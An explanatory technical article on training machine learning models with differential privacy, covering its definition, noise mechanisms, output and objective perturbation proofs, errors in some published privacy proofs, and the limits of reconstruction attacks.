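# Training models with differential privacy: output perturbation, DP-SGD and oracle-efficient methods for convex and non-convex losses

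## What it means to train a model with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far the output of a computation can depend on any single record in its input. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics about confidential databases. In machine learning, the computation is a training run and the output is a trained model. Whoever trains the model adds enough random noise at some point that the finished model would probably have been much the same if any one record had been missing. The noise reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on where it is added and on the shape of the function that training minimises.

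### Why ordinary training leaks

Much of machine learning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The trainer has a dataset D of n records, d₁ to dₙ, and a loss ℓ(θ; d), a number that grows as a model with parameters θ fits record d worse. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

L(θ; D) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; d₁) + … + ℓ(θ; dₙ)]

Many versions add a regulariser, a term that penalises large parameters. Some papers minimise the sum of the losses instead of the average, which multiplies every loss figure by n.

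The minimiser can directly reveal records in the data. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) give two examples in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. The first is the median, which minimises the total distance to the data points. In one dimension, some data point always achieves that minimum. The median of the salaries 31,000, 35,000, 38,000, 52,000 and 90,000 is 38,000, which is one person's salary. The second is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and it reveals more. People often write its solution in dual form, which for data with p features typically contains p + 1 complete records. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2018), in a paper also called *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that a classifier with a nonlinear kernel is a weighted sum of functions centred on the training points,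 so publishing it reveals those points.

Models that store no records verbatim can also leak training data. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Das and Mishra, 2024) cites reconstruction attacks that work on the outputs of linear and logistic regression. Language models reproduce training text, although some studies have overcounted how often. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens (word fragments) for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. So about a quarter of the apparent leaks were predictable text, and the rest were memorisation.

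### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Researchers call the guarantee pure when δ = 0 and approximate otherwise. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random draws, so the guarantee does not depend on where the data came from. It holds even against an attacker who knows every record but one. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) observe in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, that no deterministic training method satisfies the definition unless it ignores its data.

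If δ is too large, the definition can allow serious privacy breaches. An algorithm that independently publishes each record in full with probability δ, and publishes nothing else, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. On a million records with δ = 10⁻⁵, it exposes ten people on average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, therefore recommends a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Gaussian noise, the usual reason for a non-zero δ in machine learning, does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because it also satisfies the definition for any smaller non-zero δ with some larger ε.

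Differential privacy allows an attacker to learn about a person from facts about people in general. Dwork and colleagues use the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. If a differentially private study finds a link between smoking and lung disease, the attacker can conclude that Alice is at high risk. The definition permits this because the attacker would have drawn the same conclusion had Alice stayed out of the study. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on the European guidelines for anonymisation, notes that the guidelines also accept this kind of inference.

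Papers use different definitions of "differ in one record". Under add-or-remove, one dataset has an extra record. Under zero-out, one dataset has a blank in place of a record. Under replace-one, one dataset has any other record in its place, which amounts to a removal followed by an addition. If each record is a number between −1 and 1, adding or removing one changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing one can change it by 2. A replace-one guarantee is therefore about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. Dwork and colleagues use add-or-remove in the journal version. Bassily and colleagues use replace-one, as do Chaudhuri and colleagues.

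A larger difference between guarantees is the privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record. It may be a single training example, a sequence of text, or everything that one user contributed. The choice is awkward for text because standard private training protects one row of a batch, and the length of a row is a technical setting. The same ε and δ can therefore cover 32 tokens in one run and 128 in another. A guarantee can be converted to a larger unit, but it becomes much weaker. For k examples, ε becomes kε and δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. *How to DP-fy ML* gives the example of a user with 20 examples, for whom a per-example guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 guarantees very little. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label private systems, considered the unit essential to any reported guarantee.

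Which data the guarantee covers matters just as much. Many private language models start from an ordinary pretrained model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025), which presents a one-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start, warns that calling these fine-tuned models private creates a false sense of security, because their pretraining data have no protection.

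### What a given ε permits

By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the output of a pure ε-private algorithm can multiply the odds that a certain record was in the data by at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states the bound in this form. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the equivalent for an attacker who runs a test: with a false positive rate of α, the test detects a record that is present with probability at most min(e^ε·α, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α)). The numbers for three common values of ε, with δ = 0, are:

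| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

*How to DP-fy ML* calls ε ≤ 1 strong and anything up to 10 reasonable for a machine learning model, a target it describes as "undocumented but still widely used", although ε = 8 looks close to worthless in the table. Larger values are accepted partly because smaller ones often ruin the accuracy of large models. The table also overstates the risk for Gaussian noise, because it describes the worst algorithm compatible with each ε. By the formulas in Terada and colleagues, when a single release with Gaussian noise just meets ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the detection rate is at most about 25% at a 1% false positive rate.

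Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found the same gap in a real training configuration. At a 10% false positive rate, the full analysis limited detection to 61%, while the single pair (ε, δ) would have allowed 99.95%. They also warn against comparing values of ε computed at different δ, because a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The 2020 US census is the best-known case in which this kind of reporting understated the protection. Terada and colleagues calculate that the census guarantee limits an attacker with 1% false positives as tightly as a pure ε of about 4.25 would, although the published ε of 19.61 suggests almost no protection.

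Choosing ε is partly a policy decision. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes that the data holder decide how large a rise in an attacker's odds is tolerable, then calculate ε from that limit.

### Sensitivity and the basic mechanisms

How much noise a computation f needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that f can move when one record changes:

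Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all neighbours D and D′

Two common measures of how much a list of numbers changes are Δ₁, the sum of the absolute changes in its entries, and Δ₂, the straight-line distance between the old and new lists.

Suppose an analyst collects the ages of 1,000 people and clips each value to the range 0 to 100 before computing the mean. Replacing one person changes the mean by at most 100/1,000 = 0.1 years, so Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.1. Without clipping, the sensitivity would be infinite, because one absurd entry could change the mean by any amount. Neural network gradients raise the same problem because they generally have no fixed bound.

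The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) + Y, where Y has a density proportional to exp(−ε|y|/Δ₁). Shifting this density by Δ₁ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. For the mean age at ε = 0.5, the noise has scale 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.28 years. With 10,000 people, both would be a tenth as large. If f returns several numbers, the mechanism adds an independent draw to each.

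The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each number, with standard deviation

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

and gives approximate privacy only. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the mean age needs σ = 0.97, over three times the Laplace figure. The order reverses once the output has many coordinates. With 100 such averages over the same people, Δ₁ grows a hundredfold and Δ₂ only tenfold, so the Laplace noise on each average has a standard deviation of 28 and the Gaussian noise 9.7. Models have far more than 100 parameters, which is why Gaussian noise dominates in machine learning. The formula holds only for ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a long history of misuse at larger values and supplies corrected versions.

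The exponential mechanism handles outputs that are not numbers, such as the choice of a network architecture. The analyst gives each candidate r a score G(D, r), and the mechanism picks r with probability proportional to exp(ε·G(D, r)/(2Δ)), where Δ is the sensitivity of the score. To report the mean age as a whole number, the analyst could score each candidate by the negative of its distance from the true mean, so that Δ is again 0.1. If the true mean is 41 and ε = 0.5, each additional year of error multiplies a candidate's probability by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, and the mechanism returns 41 about 85% of the time.

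Two properties make it possible to build training algorithms from these small parts. First, anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is private with the same ε and δ. Second, the privacy losses from repeated releases add up. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish an ε-private study, the patients in both studies have a combined guarantee of 2ε. Similarly, a trainer who fits a model with ten different settings and compares the results incurs privacy loss from all ten fits. Over thousands of training steps, simple addition overstates the total privacy loss, and sharper accounting methods give tighter bounds.

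### The shape of the loss

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Both θ² and |θ| are convex. The function θ⁴ − 2θ² + 0.3θ is not convex because it has two separate valleys, a deeper one near −1 and a shallower one near 1. A solver that starts on the right can settle in the shallower valley, which is a local minimum but not the global one.

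A strongly convex function is a convex function with a minimum upward curvature everywhere. With constant λ, it must lie above each of its tangent lines by at least (λ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. For example, θ² is strongly convex with λ = 2, but |θ| is not strongly convex for any positive λ because it is linear on either side of zero.

A function is L-Lipschitz if the size of its slope never exceeds L. For example, |θ| is 1-Lipschitz. The slope of θ² is unbounded on the whole line, so θ² is not Lipschitz there, but it is 2-Lipschitz on the interval from −1 to 1. Smoothness limits how fast the slope can change. The slope of θ² changes at the constant rate 2, so θ² is 2-smooth. The function |θ| is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The losses used for the median and the support vector machine have the same kind of kink.

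Excess risk measures how much higher a private model's loss is than the lowest achievable loss. The excess empirical risk is L(θ̂; D) − L(θ*; D), where θ̂ is the private model and θ* the true minimiser on the training data. The excess population risk makes the same comparison on new data from the same source, against the best parameters for that source. Authors usually report the average over the algorithm's random draws. The two risks can differ, as the mean age shows. The mean minimises the average of (θ − d)² on the training data, and adding noise Y to it raises that average by Y². At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise therefore adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 on average. The excess population risk also includes sampling error, because the mean of 1,000 ages differs by chance from the population mean. If ages have a standard deviation of 20, this error adds 20²/1,000 = 0.4 on average, five times as much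 as the privacy noise.

### Where the noise goes in

A trainer can add noise to the data themselves, but the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls this uncommon because so much noise may leave nothing to learn. Trainers usually add noise to the final parameters, the loss or the gradient steps instead. Applying any of these methods to a non-convex loss risks an inaccurate model if only the accuracy proof assumes convexity. If the privacy proof also assumes it, the trainer loses the privacy guarantee and cannot detect the loss of that guarantee by inspecting the finished model.

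Output perturbation trains without noise and then adds noise to the final parameters. Its privacy proof has to bound how far the minimiser moves when one record changes, and strong convexity gives that bound. Without strong convexity, changing one record can move the minimiser a long way. In the two-valley function above, the sign of the term 0.3θ determines which valley is deeper. If the coefficient were small enough, changing a single record among millions could flip its sign and move the minimiser from −1 to 1.

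Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss and releases the minimiser of the sum. Its privacy proof also uses convexity. Chaudhuri and colleagues further require a strongly convex regulariser and a differentiable loss, so their proof does not cover the standard support vector machine unless its loss is smoothed first. The classical proofs for both output and objective perturbation assume that the solver reaches the global minimum.

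The exponential mechanism can choose a whole parameter vector, with probability falling exponentially in its loss. If the sample is drawn exactly, privacy requires only a Lipschitz loss and a bounded set of parameters. But the polynomial-time sampler of Bassily and colleagues only approximates the right distribution, and it relies on convexity to come close enough, so its privacy also depends on convexity.

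Gradient perturbation, usually in the form of DP-SGD, adds noise at every step of training. Its privacy proof requires a limit on how much one record can contribute to a gradient. A Lipschitz loss provides that limit; otherwise, the trainer clips each record's gradient to a maximum length. Bassily and colleagues' analysis of noisy gradient descent uses convexity only to bound excess risk, not to prove privacy. The privacy guarantee therefore still holds for deep networks, even though their losses are non-convex and training stops well short of any global minimum. However, the convex bounds on excess risk no longer apply, so they can't be used to predict the model's accuracy.

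## Output perturbation: adding noise to the finished model

Output perturbation leaves training unchanged. The trainer finds the minimiser with an ordinary solver, adds one random vector to it and publishes the sum. The hard part is working out how long the vector has to be.

Chaudhuri and colleagues solved this for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. They minimise the average loss plus a regulariser:

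J(θ; D) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; d₁) + … + ℓ(θ; dₙ)] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The loss ℓ must be convex, differentiable and L-Lipschitz. Chaudhuri and colleagues get L = 1 by scaling each record's features to a length of at most 1. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the minimiser θ* of J.
2. Draw a noise vector b, whose scale depends on n, λ, L and ε but not on the data.
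3. Publish θ* + b.

The regulariser normally serves to prevent overfitting. Here it also makes J strongly convex with constant λ, which limits how far changing one record can move the minimum.

### How far one record can move the minimiser

Suppose two datasets D and D′ differ in one record, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that minimise J on D and D′ respectively. The proof uses the gradient of J, the vector of its slopes along each parameter.

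1. Subtract one function from the other. The shared records cancel, and so does the regulariser, which leaves g(θ) = J(θ; D′) − J(θ; D) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; new record) − ℓ(θ; old record)]. Each loss has a slope of at most L, so the gradient of g is never longer than 2L/n.
2. At θ₂ the gradient of J(θ; D′) is zero. The gradient of J(θ; D) at the same point must therefore be exactly opposite to that of g, so its length is also at most 2L/n. In other words, the old function is almost flat at the new minimiser.
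3. A strongly convex function cannot be almost flat far from its minimum. At a distance r from θ₁, the gradient of J(θ; D) has a length of at least λr.
4. Put r = ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. Then λr ≤ 2L/n, so

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ 2L/(nλ)

*Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) extends the bound to strongly convex losses that are not differentiable. It also shows that the bound cannot be improved much, because for some losses the minimiser moves by L/(nλ).

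The factor 1/n comes from averaging the loss over n records. Some trainers instead minimise the largest loss on any record, so that the model does not do badly on anyone. For these objectives, Lowy and Razaviyayn can only bound the movement by 2L/λ, so collecting more data does not reduce the noise.

### Drawing the noise

For pure ε-differential privacy, the trainer adds a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), where β = ε/Δ and Δ is the bound 2L/(nλ). With L = 1, this gives β = nλε/2. For any vector the trainer might publish, the noise needed to produce it from D differs from the noise needed to produce it from D′ by θ₂ − θ₁. The lengths of the two noise vectors therefore differ by at most Δ, and their densities by a factor of at most e^(βΔ) = e^ε.

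To sample this noise, the trainer picks a direction uniformly at random and draws a length from a Gamma distribution with mean d/β, where d is the number of parameters. This is the Laplace mechanism when d = 1. For models with many parameters, adding independent Laplace noise to each one would make the noise vector about 1.4 times as long, because that noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in the parameters, which can be √d times as large as Δ.

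For approximate privacy, the trainer can add Gaussian noise to each parameter, with the standard deviation σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε from the previous section. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so it grows with the square root of the number of parameters d rather than linearly.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier with d = 100 parameters on n = 100,000 patients, with λ = 0.01, L = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One patient can move the minimiser by at most 2/(100,000 × 0.01) = 0.002. For pure privacy, β = 0.5/0.002 = 250, and the noise has an average length of 100/250 = 0.4, which is 200 times that maximum movement. For Gaussian noise, σ = 0.0194 and the length is about 0.19, or roughly 100 times the maximum movement. The noise is this large because it has to hide a shift in any of 100 directions.

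Lowy and Razaviyayn use a Gaussian formula that, unlike the classical one, holds for ε above 1. In the hospital example, it also reduces the length of the noise vector slightly, to 0.18.

### How much the loss rises

A Lipschitz loss can rise by up to L‖b‖ when the parameters move by b. The function |θ| reaches this bound, since moving away from its minimum raises it by the full distance moved. By this bound, the hospital's loss could rise by 0.4 with pure privacy or 0.19 with Gaussian noise. Either increase would be serious, because a logistic classifier that ignores its input can achieve a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

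A smooth loss rises much less. If its slope changes at a rate of at most M, moving from θ to θ + b raises the loss by at most the slope at θ times b, plus (M/2)‖b‖². The slope term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2017) use this in *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives* to show that the expected rise is at most (M/2) times the average of ‖b‖². Logistic loss has M = 1/4 when the feature vectors have length at most 1, so the hospital's expected loss rises by at most 0.020 with pure privacy and 0.005 with Gaussian noise.

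For a linear classifier, even these figures are pessimistic. The noise changes a patient's prediction only through its component along that patient's features, and with 100 parameters this component is typically a tenth of the noise vector's length. By the same calculation, the expected rise in loss is then at most about 0.0002 for pure privacy. The regulariser may raise the average loss far more, by up to (0.01/2) × 5² = 0.125 if the best unregularised parameters have a length of 5.

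Smoothness also changes how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows. The length of the noise is proportional to d/(nε), or √d/(nε) for Gaussian noise. With ten times as much data, the error falls tenfold if the loss rises in proportion to that length, and a hundredfold if it rises with the square of the length.

Without strong convexity, the movement bound does not apply. Lowy and Razaviyayn therefore add a regulariser and choose λ to balance two sources of error. The noise adds about 2L²d/(λnε), and the regulariser adds up to λR²/2, where R is the length of the best parameter vector. The sum is smallest when λ is about (2L/R)·√(d/(nε)), which gives a total error of about 2LR·√(d/(nε)). Zhang and colleagues instead run gradient descent for a limited number of steps, so that one record can have only a small effect on the result. This gives a better rate for smooth losses.

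The table shows how the guaranteed excess empirical risk depends on d, n and ε. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Pure ε | Gaussian noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, Lipschitz | (d/(nε))^(1/2) | (√d/(nε))^(1/2) | Lowy and Razaviyayn |
| Convex, Lipschitz, smooth | (d/(nε))^(2/3) | (√d/(nε))^(2/3) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Strongly convex, Lipschitz | d/(nε) | √d/(nε) | Lowy and Razaviyayn |
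| Strongly convex, Lipschitz, smooth | (d/(nε))² | (√d/(nε))² | Zhang and colleagues |

Only the rate in the last row matches the best rate any private method can achieve. Output perturbation is therefore a good choice for regularised logistic regression. For losses with kinks, other methods are better in theory.

Comparing several values of λ adds to the privacy loss. To avoid this, Chaudhuri and colleagues split the data into equal parts, train one model with each candidate value on its own part, and count every model's errors on the last part. The exponential mechanism then picks a model, favouring those with few errors. Each record affects only one part, so the privacy losses do not add up. However, each model is trained on less data. If the hospital compared three values of λ, each model would have 25,000 patients, and its noise vector would be four times as long.

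### Solvers that stop before the minimum

The proof assumes that the solver returns the exact minimiser, but numerical solvers stop once they are close enough to it. If two runs each stop within a distance a of their own minimiser, their results can be up to 2a further apart than the minimisers. Because J is strongly convex, a point where its gradient has length v lies within v/λ of the minimiser, which gives a bound on a. If the hospital's solver stops only once the gradient is shorter than 10⁻⁶, then a is at most 0.0001 and the sensitivity rises from 0.002 to 0.0022.

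The alternative is to bound how far apart two training runs can end up, without reference to the minimiser. Zhang and colleagues do this for gradient descent, which computes the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. When the loss is strongly convex and smooth, their bound is roughly 5L/(nλ), regardless of the number of steps. This is two and a half times the bound for exact minimisers, but the method needs only a logarithmic number of passes over the data. The noisy gradient method of Bassily and colleagues takes about n² single-record steps, or n passes.

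Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, apply the idea to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each record. They shuffle the records, go through them k times and add noise to the final parameters. The shuffle does not depend on what the records contain, so it is enough to compare two runs that visit neighbouring datasets in the same order. Both start from the same point. At each step, one of two things happens:

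- **Both runs use the same record.** If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is at most 2/M, this step cannot increase the distance between the runs.
- **The runs use the record that differs.** Each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

The differing record comes up once per pass, so after k passes the runs are at most 2kLη apart. With n = 100,000, L = 1, ten passes and a step size of 1/√n, the bound is 0.063. This is much larger than the hospital's 0.002, but it requires no regulariser.

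Strong convexity gives a better bound, because every step on a shared record brings the runs closer together. Wu and colleagues use a step size of 1/(λt) at step t, with a cap on the earliest steps. By the final step T, a change made at step t has shrunk to t/T of its original size. The differing record adds at most 2L/(λt) to the distance between the runs each time it is used, and at most 2L/(λT) of that remains at the end. It is used k times in T = kn steps, so the total is at most 2L/(nλ). This equals the bound for exact minimisers and does not depend on the number of passes.

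Wu and colleagues built the method into Bismarck, a system that runs SGD inside a database. The change took about ten lines of Python, whereas two earlier methods that add noise at every update took dozens of lines of C. The earlier methods ran two to three times slower with batches of 10 records and up to six times slower with single records. With batches of 500, the difference in speed practically disappeared.

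Wu and colleagues tested accuracy using logistic regression on three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), protein data and forest cover types, with about 60,000 to 500,000 training records. They randomly projected the digits' 784 features down to 50 to limit the noise. ε ranged from 0.1 to 4 for the digits and from 0.01 to 0.4 for the other datasets. Bolt-on SGD was more accurate than both earlier methods in every test, by up to a factor of four.

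Some of these results rely on an incorrect sensitivity bound. All the accuracy tests used batches of 50, so Wu and colleagues divided the sensitivity by 50. This is correct for convex losses with a constant step size, because one record supplies only a fiftieth of each update, but it is wrong for strongly convex losses. In that case, the difference one record makes to the model shrinks with each later step, and larger batches mean fewer steps. The reduced shrinkage cancels the benefit of the record's smaller share in each update.

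The error shows up in a simple case where each record z lies between −1 and 1 and the loss is (λ/2)(θ − z)². With a step size of 1/(λt), where t counts batches, one pass of SGD returns exactly the mean of the data, whatever the batch size. Replacing one record can move the mean by 2/n, but the divided bound is only 0.08/n. The stated ε is therefore unproven for the strongly convex models in the experiments. The tests on merely convex losses are unaffected.

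### What goes wrong without convexity

Consider a loss with two valleys, similar to the example in the previous section:

ℓ(θ; z) = θ⁴ − 2θ² + 0.3zθ

Each record z is either −1 or +1, and θ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The loss is Lipschitz and smooth on this interval. Suppose that 50,001 records are −1 and 50,000 are +1. The average loss is then θ⁴ − 2θ² − 0.000003θ, and its minimum is very close to θ = +1. If one record changes from −1 to +1, the last term changes sign and the minimum jumps to about −1. The same happens for any odd number of records split this evenly, so the sensitivity is about 2 no matter how much data the trainer collects.

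A trainer who overlooked this and used the hospital's sensitivity of 0.002 would add Laplace noise of scale 0.004 for ε = 0.5. The published parameter would be close to +1 for one dataset and close to −1 for the other, so anyone who knew all the other records could infer the last one. The true ε would be about 2/0.004 = 500. With the correct sensitivity, the published parameter would be too noisy to be useful, because the noise would have scale 4 on an interval only 3 wide.

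A regulariser could make the loss convex, but only by removing the structure that the model is meant to learn. In this example, convexity requires λ = 4, where the penalty cancels the −2θ² term and leaves a single valley around zero.

In practice, the jump may never happen. Gradient descent that starts at 0.5 ends up in the right-hand valley for both datasets. But the privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and the drift argument behind bolt-on SGD gives no useful bound here. On a non-convex loss, a step on a shared record can multiply the gap between two runs by up to 1 + ηM. Even if ηM is only 0.01, a thousand such steps could multiply a small gap by about 21,000.

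In the example, changing one record changes the average loss by at most 0.9/n at any point, but it moves the minimiser by 2. Output perturbation must scale its noise to the movement of the minimiser rather than to the change in the loss.

Language models have made this mistake. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models 713 yes-or-no questions about whether an algorithm satisfies a stated privacy guarantee. One question adapts a theorem by Lowy and Razaviyayn, who define the "sensitivity" of a loss function as the distance that its minimiser can move. The question omits this definition, so "sensitivity" takes its usual meaning, the change in the function's value. The noise is then too small in general, so the correct answer is no.

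In five attempts, Gemini 3 Pro never gave that answer, GPT-5.4 gave it once, GPT-5.5 twice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 three times each. Wang and colleagues found that the models often assumed the missing definition. A reader who knows the original theorem might do the same, so this is partly a matter of interpretation. But a trainer who asked a model to check a real system could receive a proof for a different algorithm. Output perturbation was among the three hardest topics for the four strongest models, which averaged 57% accuracy on it, although the benchmark has only three questions on the topic.

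### Other noise shapes

Since the noise vector is long in high dimensions, researchers have looked for distributions that achieve the same privacy with shorter vectors. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, propose choosing the vector's direction uniformly at random and drawing its length from the absolute value of a one-dimensional Gaussian. They calculate that in high dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the squared length need only be about 1/127 of that of classical Gaussian noise. They report better accuracy at the same stated ε and δ for convex models trained with output or objective perturbation, and similar accuracy at smaller stated ε and δ for neural networks trained with noisy gradients.

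The privacy proof mistakenly compares the probabilities of two noise vectors by comparing only the probabilities of their lengths. In d dimensions, a sphere of radius r has an area proportional to r^(d−1), so vectors of a given length are spread more thinly as the length grows. The proof therefore omits a factor of (‖b′‖/‖b‖)^(d−1) from the ratio of the densities, where b and b′ are the noise vectors that produce the same output from the two datasets.

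The omission invalidates the guarantee, on which all the reported gains depend. With 100 parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the proposed noise has about a 3.5% chance of being shorter than Δ/2, which would put the published model within Δ/2 of the true one. Training on a neighbouring dataset whose minimiser is a distance Δ away has almost no chance of producing a model in that region, because the noise would need both the right length and almost exactly the right direction. The true δ is therefore at least about 0.035, which is 3,500 times the stated value.

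### Recovering a record from a published model

Output perturbation is simple enough that researchers can calculate when an attack on it will succeed. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) studies an attacker who knows every training record but one and tries to reconstruct the remaining record's features. The model is a regularised linear regression that limits how much any one error can affect the fit, and Gaussian noise is added to its parameters. The paper measures privacy by ρ, the parameter of a related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian output perturbation, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and a smaller ρ means stronger privacy.

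The attack uses the same fact as the sensitivity proof, that the gradient is zero at the minimum. The unknown record's contribution to the gradient must therefore cancel that of the regulariser and all the other records, which the attacker can calculate. In linear regression, a record's contribution is a multiple of its feature vector, so without noise the attacker would learn the vector's exact direction, up to sign, provided the record affects the fit. When noise has been added, the attacker does the same calculation at the published parameters and gets an approximate direction. The sign is still unknown, so for an image the attacker has to choose between the picture and its negative.

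Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds when ρ is much larger than d, the number of features, provided the regularisation is strong enough and there are enough records. They also prove a lower bound on the error of any attack on any private training method. If the unknown features are independent standard Gaussians, the squared error of any reconstruction, relative to the squared length of the features, averages at least e^(−2ρ/d). At ρ = d/10 this bound is 82%, so the attacker learns little. At ρ = 5d it is below 0.01%, which no longer rules out an accurate reconstruction.

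In the hospital example, ρ is about 0.005 and d is 100, so an attacker has no realistic chance of reconstructing a record. The noise would have to be about 137 times smaller before ρ reached d. Setting ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives weak protection against an attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the data, but it still corresponds to a ρ of only about 1.05. A trainer who worries only about reconstruction could therefore add much less noise than usual. The usual values of ε still matter where presence in the dataset is itself sensitive, as it would be for patients at a clinic for one disease.

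Protection can be weaker than the number of features suggests. If the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, the threshold drops to the dimension of that subspace. Experiments on photographs of elephants and pandas showed the expected transition near ρ = d at several image resolutions. On small photographs of frogs and trucks, the attacker estimated the main directions of variation from the known images and reconstructed only the part of the target that lay along them. The error then depended on ρ divided by the number of directions. With as few as 10 directions, the error levelled off at large ρ, because so few directions cannot represent a whole photograph.

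## Objective perturbation: adding noise to the loss before minimising it

Objective perturbation adds random noise to the loss and publishes the exact minimiser of the sum. Output perturbation, by contrast, adds equally strong noise in every direction, including directions in which a small step raises the loss steeply. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed objective perturbation for logistic regression in 2008. Chaudhuri and colleagues later extended it to other linear classifiers and corrected an error in the original argument.

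The method starts from the regularised loss J(θ; D) of the previous section, with features scaled so that L = 1. It also needs a number c that bounds the second derivative of each record's loss. For logistic loss, c = 1/4. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute a reduced privacy parameter, ε′ = ε − ln(1 + 2c/(nλ) + c²/(n²λ²)).
2. Draw a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2).
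3. Publish the θ that minimises J(θ; D) + bᵀθ/n.

The term bᵀθ is the sum of the parameters, each multiplied by its own noise value. Its graph is a sloping plane, so adding it tilts the loss. A tilt of slope s moves the minimum of the bowl (h/2)θ² by s/h, so the minimum moves less in a steep bowl than in a shallow one.

For the hospital in the previous section, with n = 100,000, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the correction is only 0.0005, so ε′ is 0.4995. With 100 parameters, b has an average length of about 400, and dividing by n gives a tilt of slope 0.004. The correction matters more when nλ is small. With 1,000 records and λ = 0.001, it would be 0.446, which reduces ε′ to 0.054 and makes the noise nine times as strong. If the correction would be at least as large as ε, the algorithm strengthens the regulariser until the correction equals ε/2, and uses the other half for the noise.

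### Why the output is private

The proof compares how likely the same output θ is under two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record.

1. At the published θ, the gradient of the tilted loss is zero, so b = −n∇J(θ; D). Only one noise vector can therefore produce a given output from D. Conversely, a strongly convex function has only one minimum, so each noise vector produces only one output.
2. Let b and b′ be the noise vectors that produce θ from D and D′. The shared records and the regulariser cancel, and b − b′ is the difference between two single-record gradients. Its length is at most 2, so the two noise densities differ by a factor of at most e^(ε′).
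3. The density of outputs also depends on curvature. Where J curves sharply, a wide range of noise vectors leads to a narrow range of outputs, which raises the density there. The size of this effect is the determinant of A, the matrix of second derivatives of nJ.
4. Replacing a record removes one term from A and adds another. In a linear classifier, each term adds curvature of at most c, and only along that record's feature vector. All other directions keep their curvature, which is at least nλ. The determinant therefore changes by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))².
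5. The two factors multiply to e^(ε′) · (1 + c/(nλ))², which equals e^ε by the choice of ε′.

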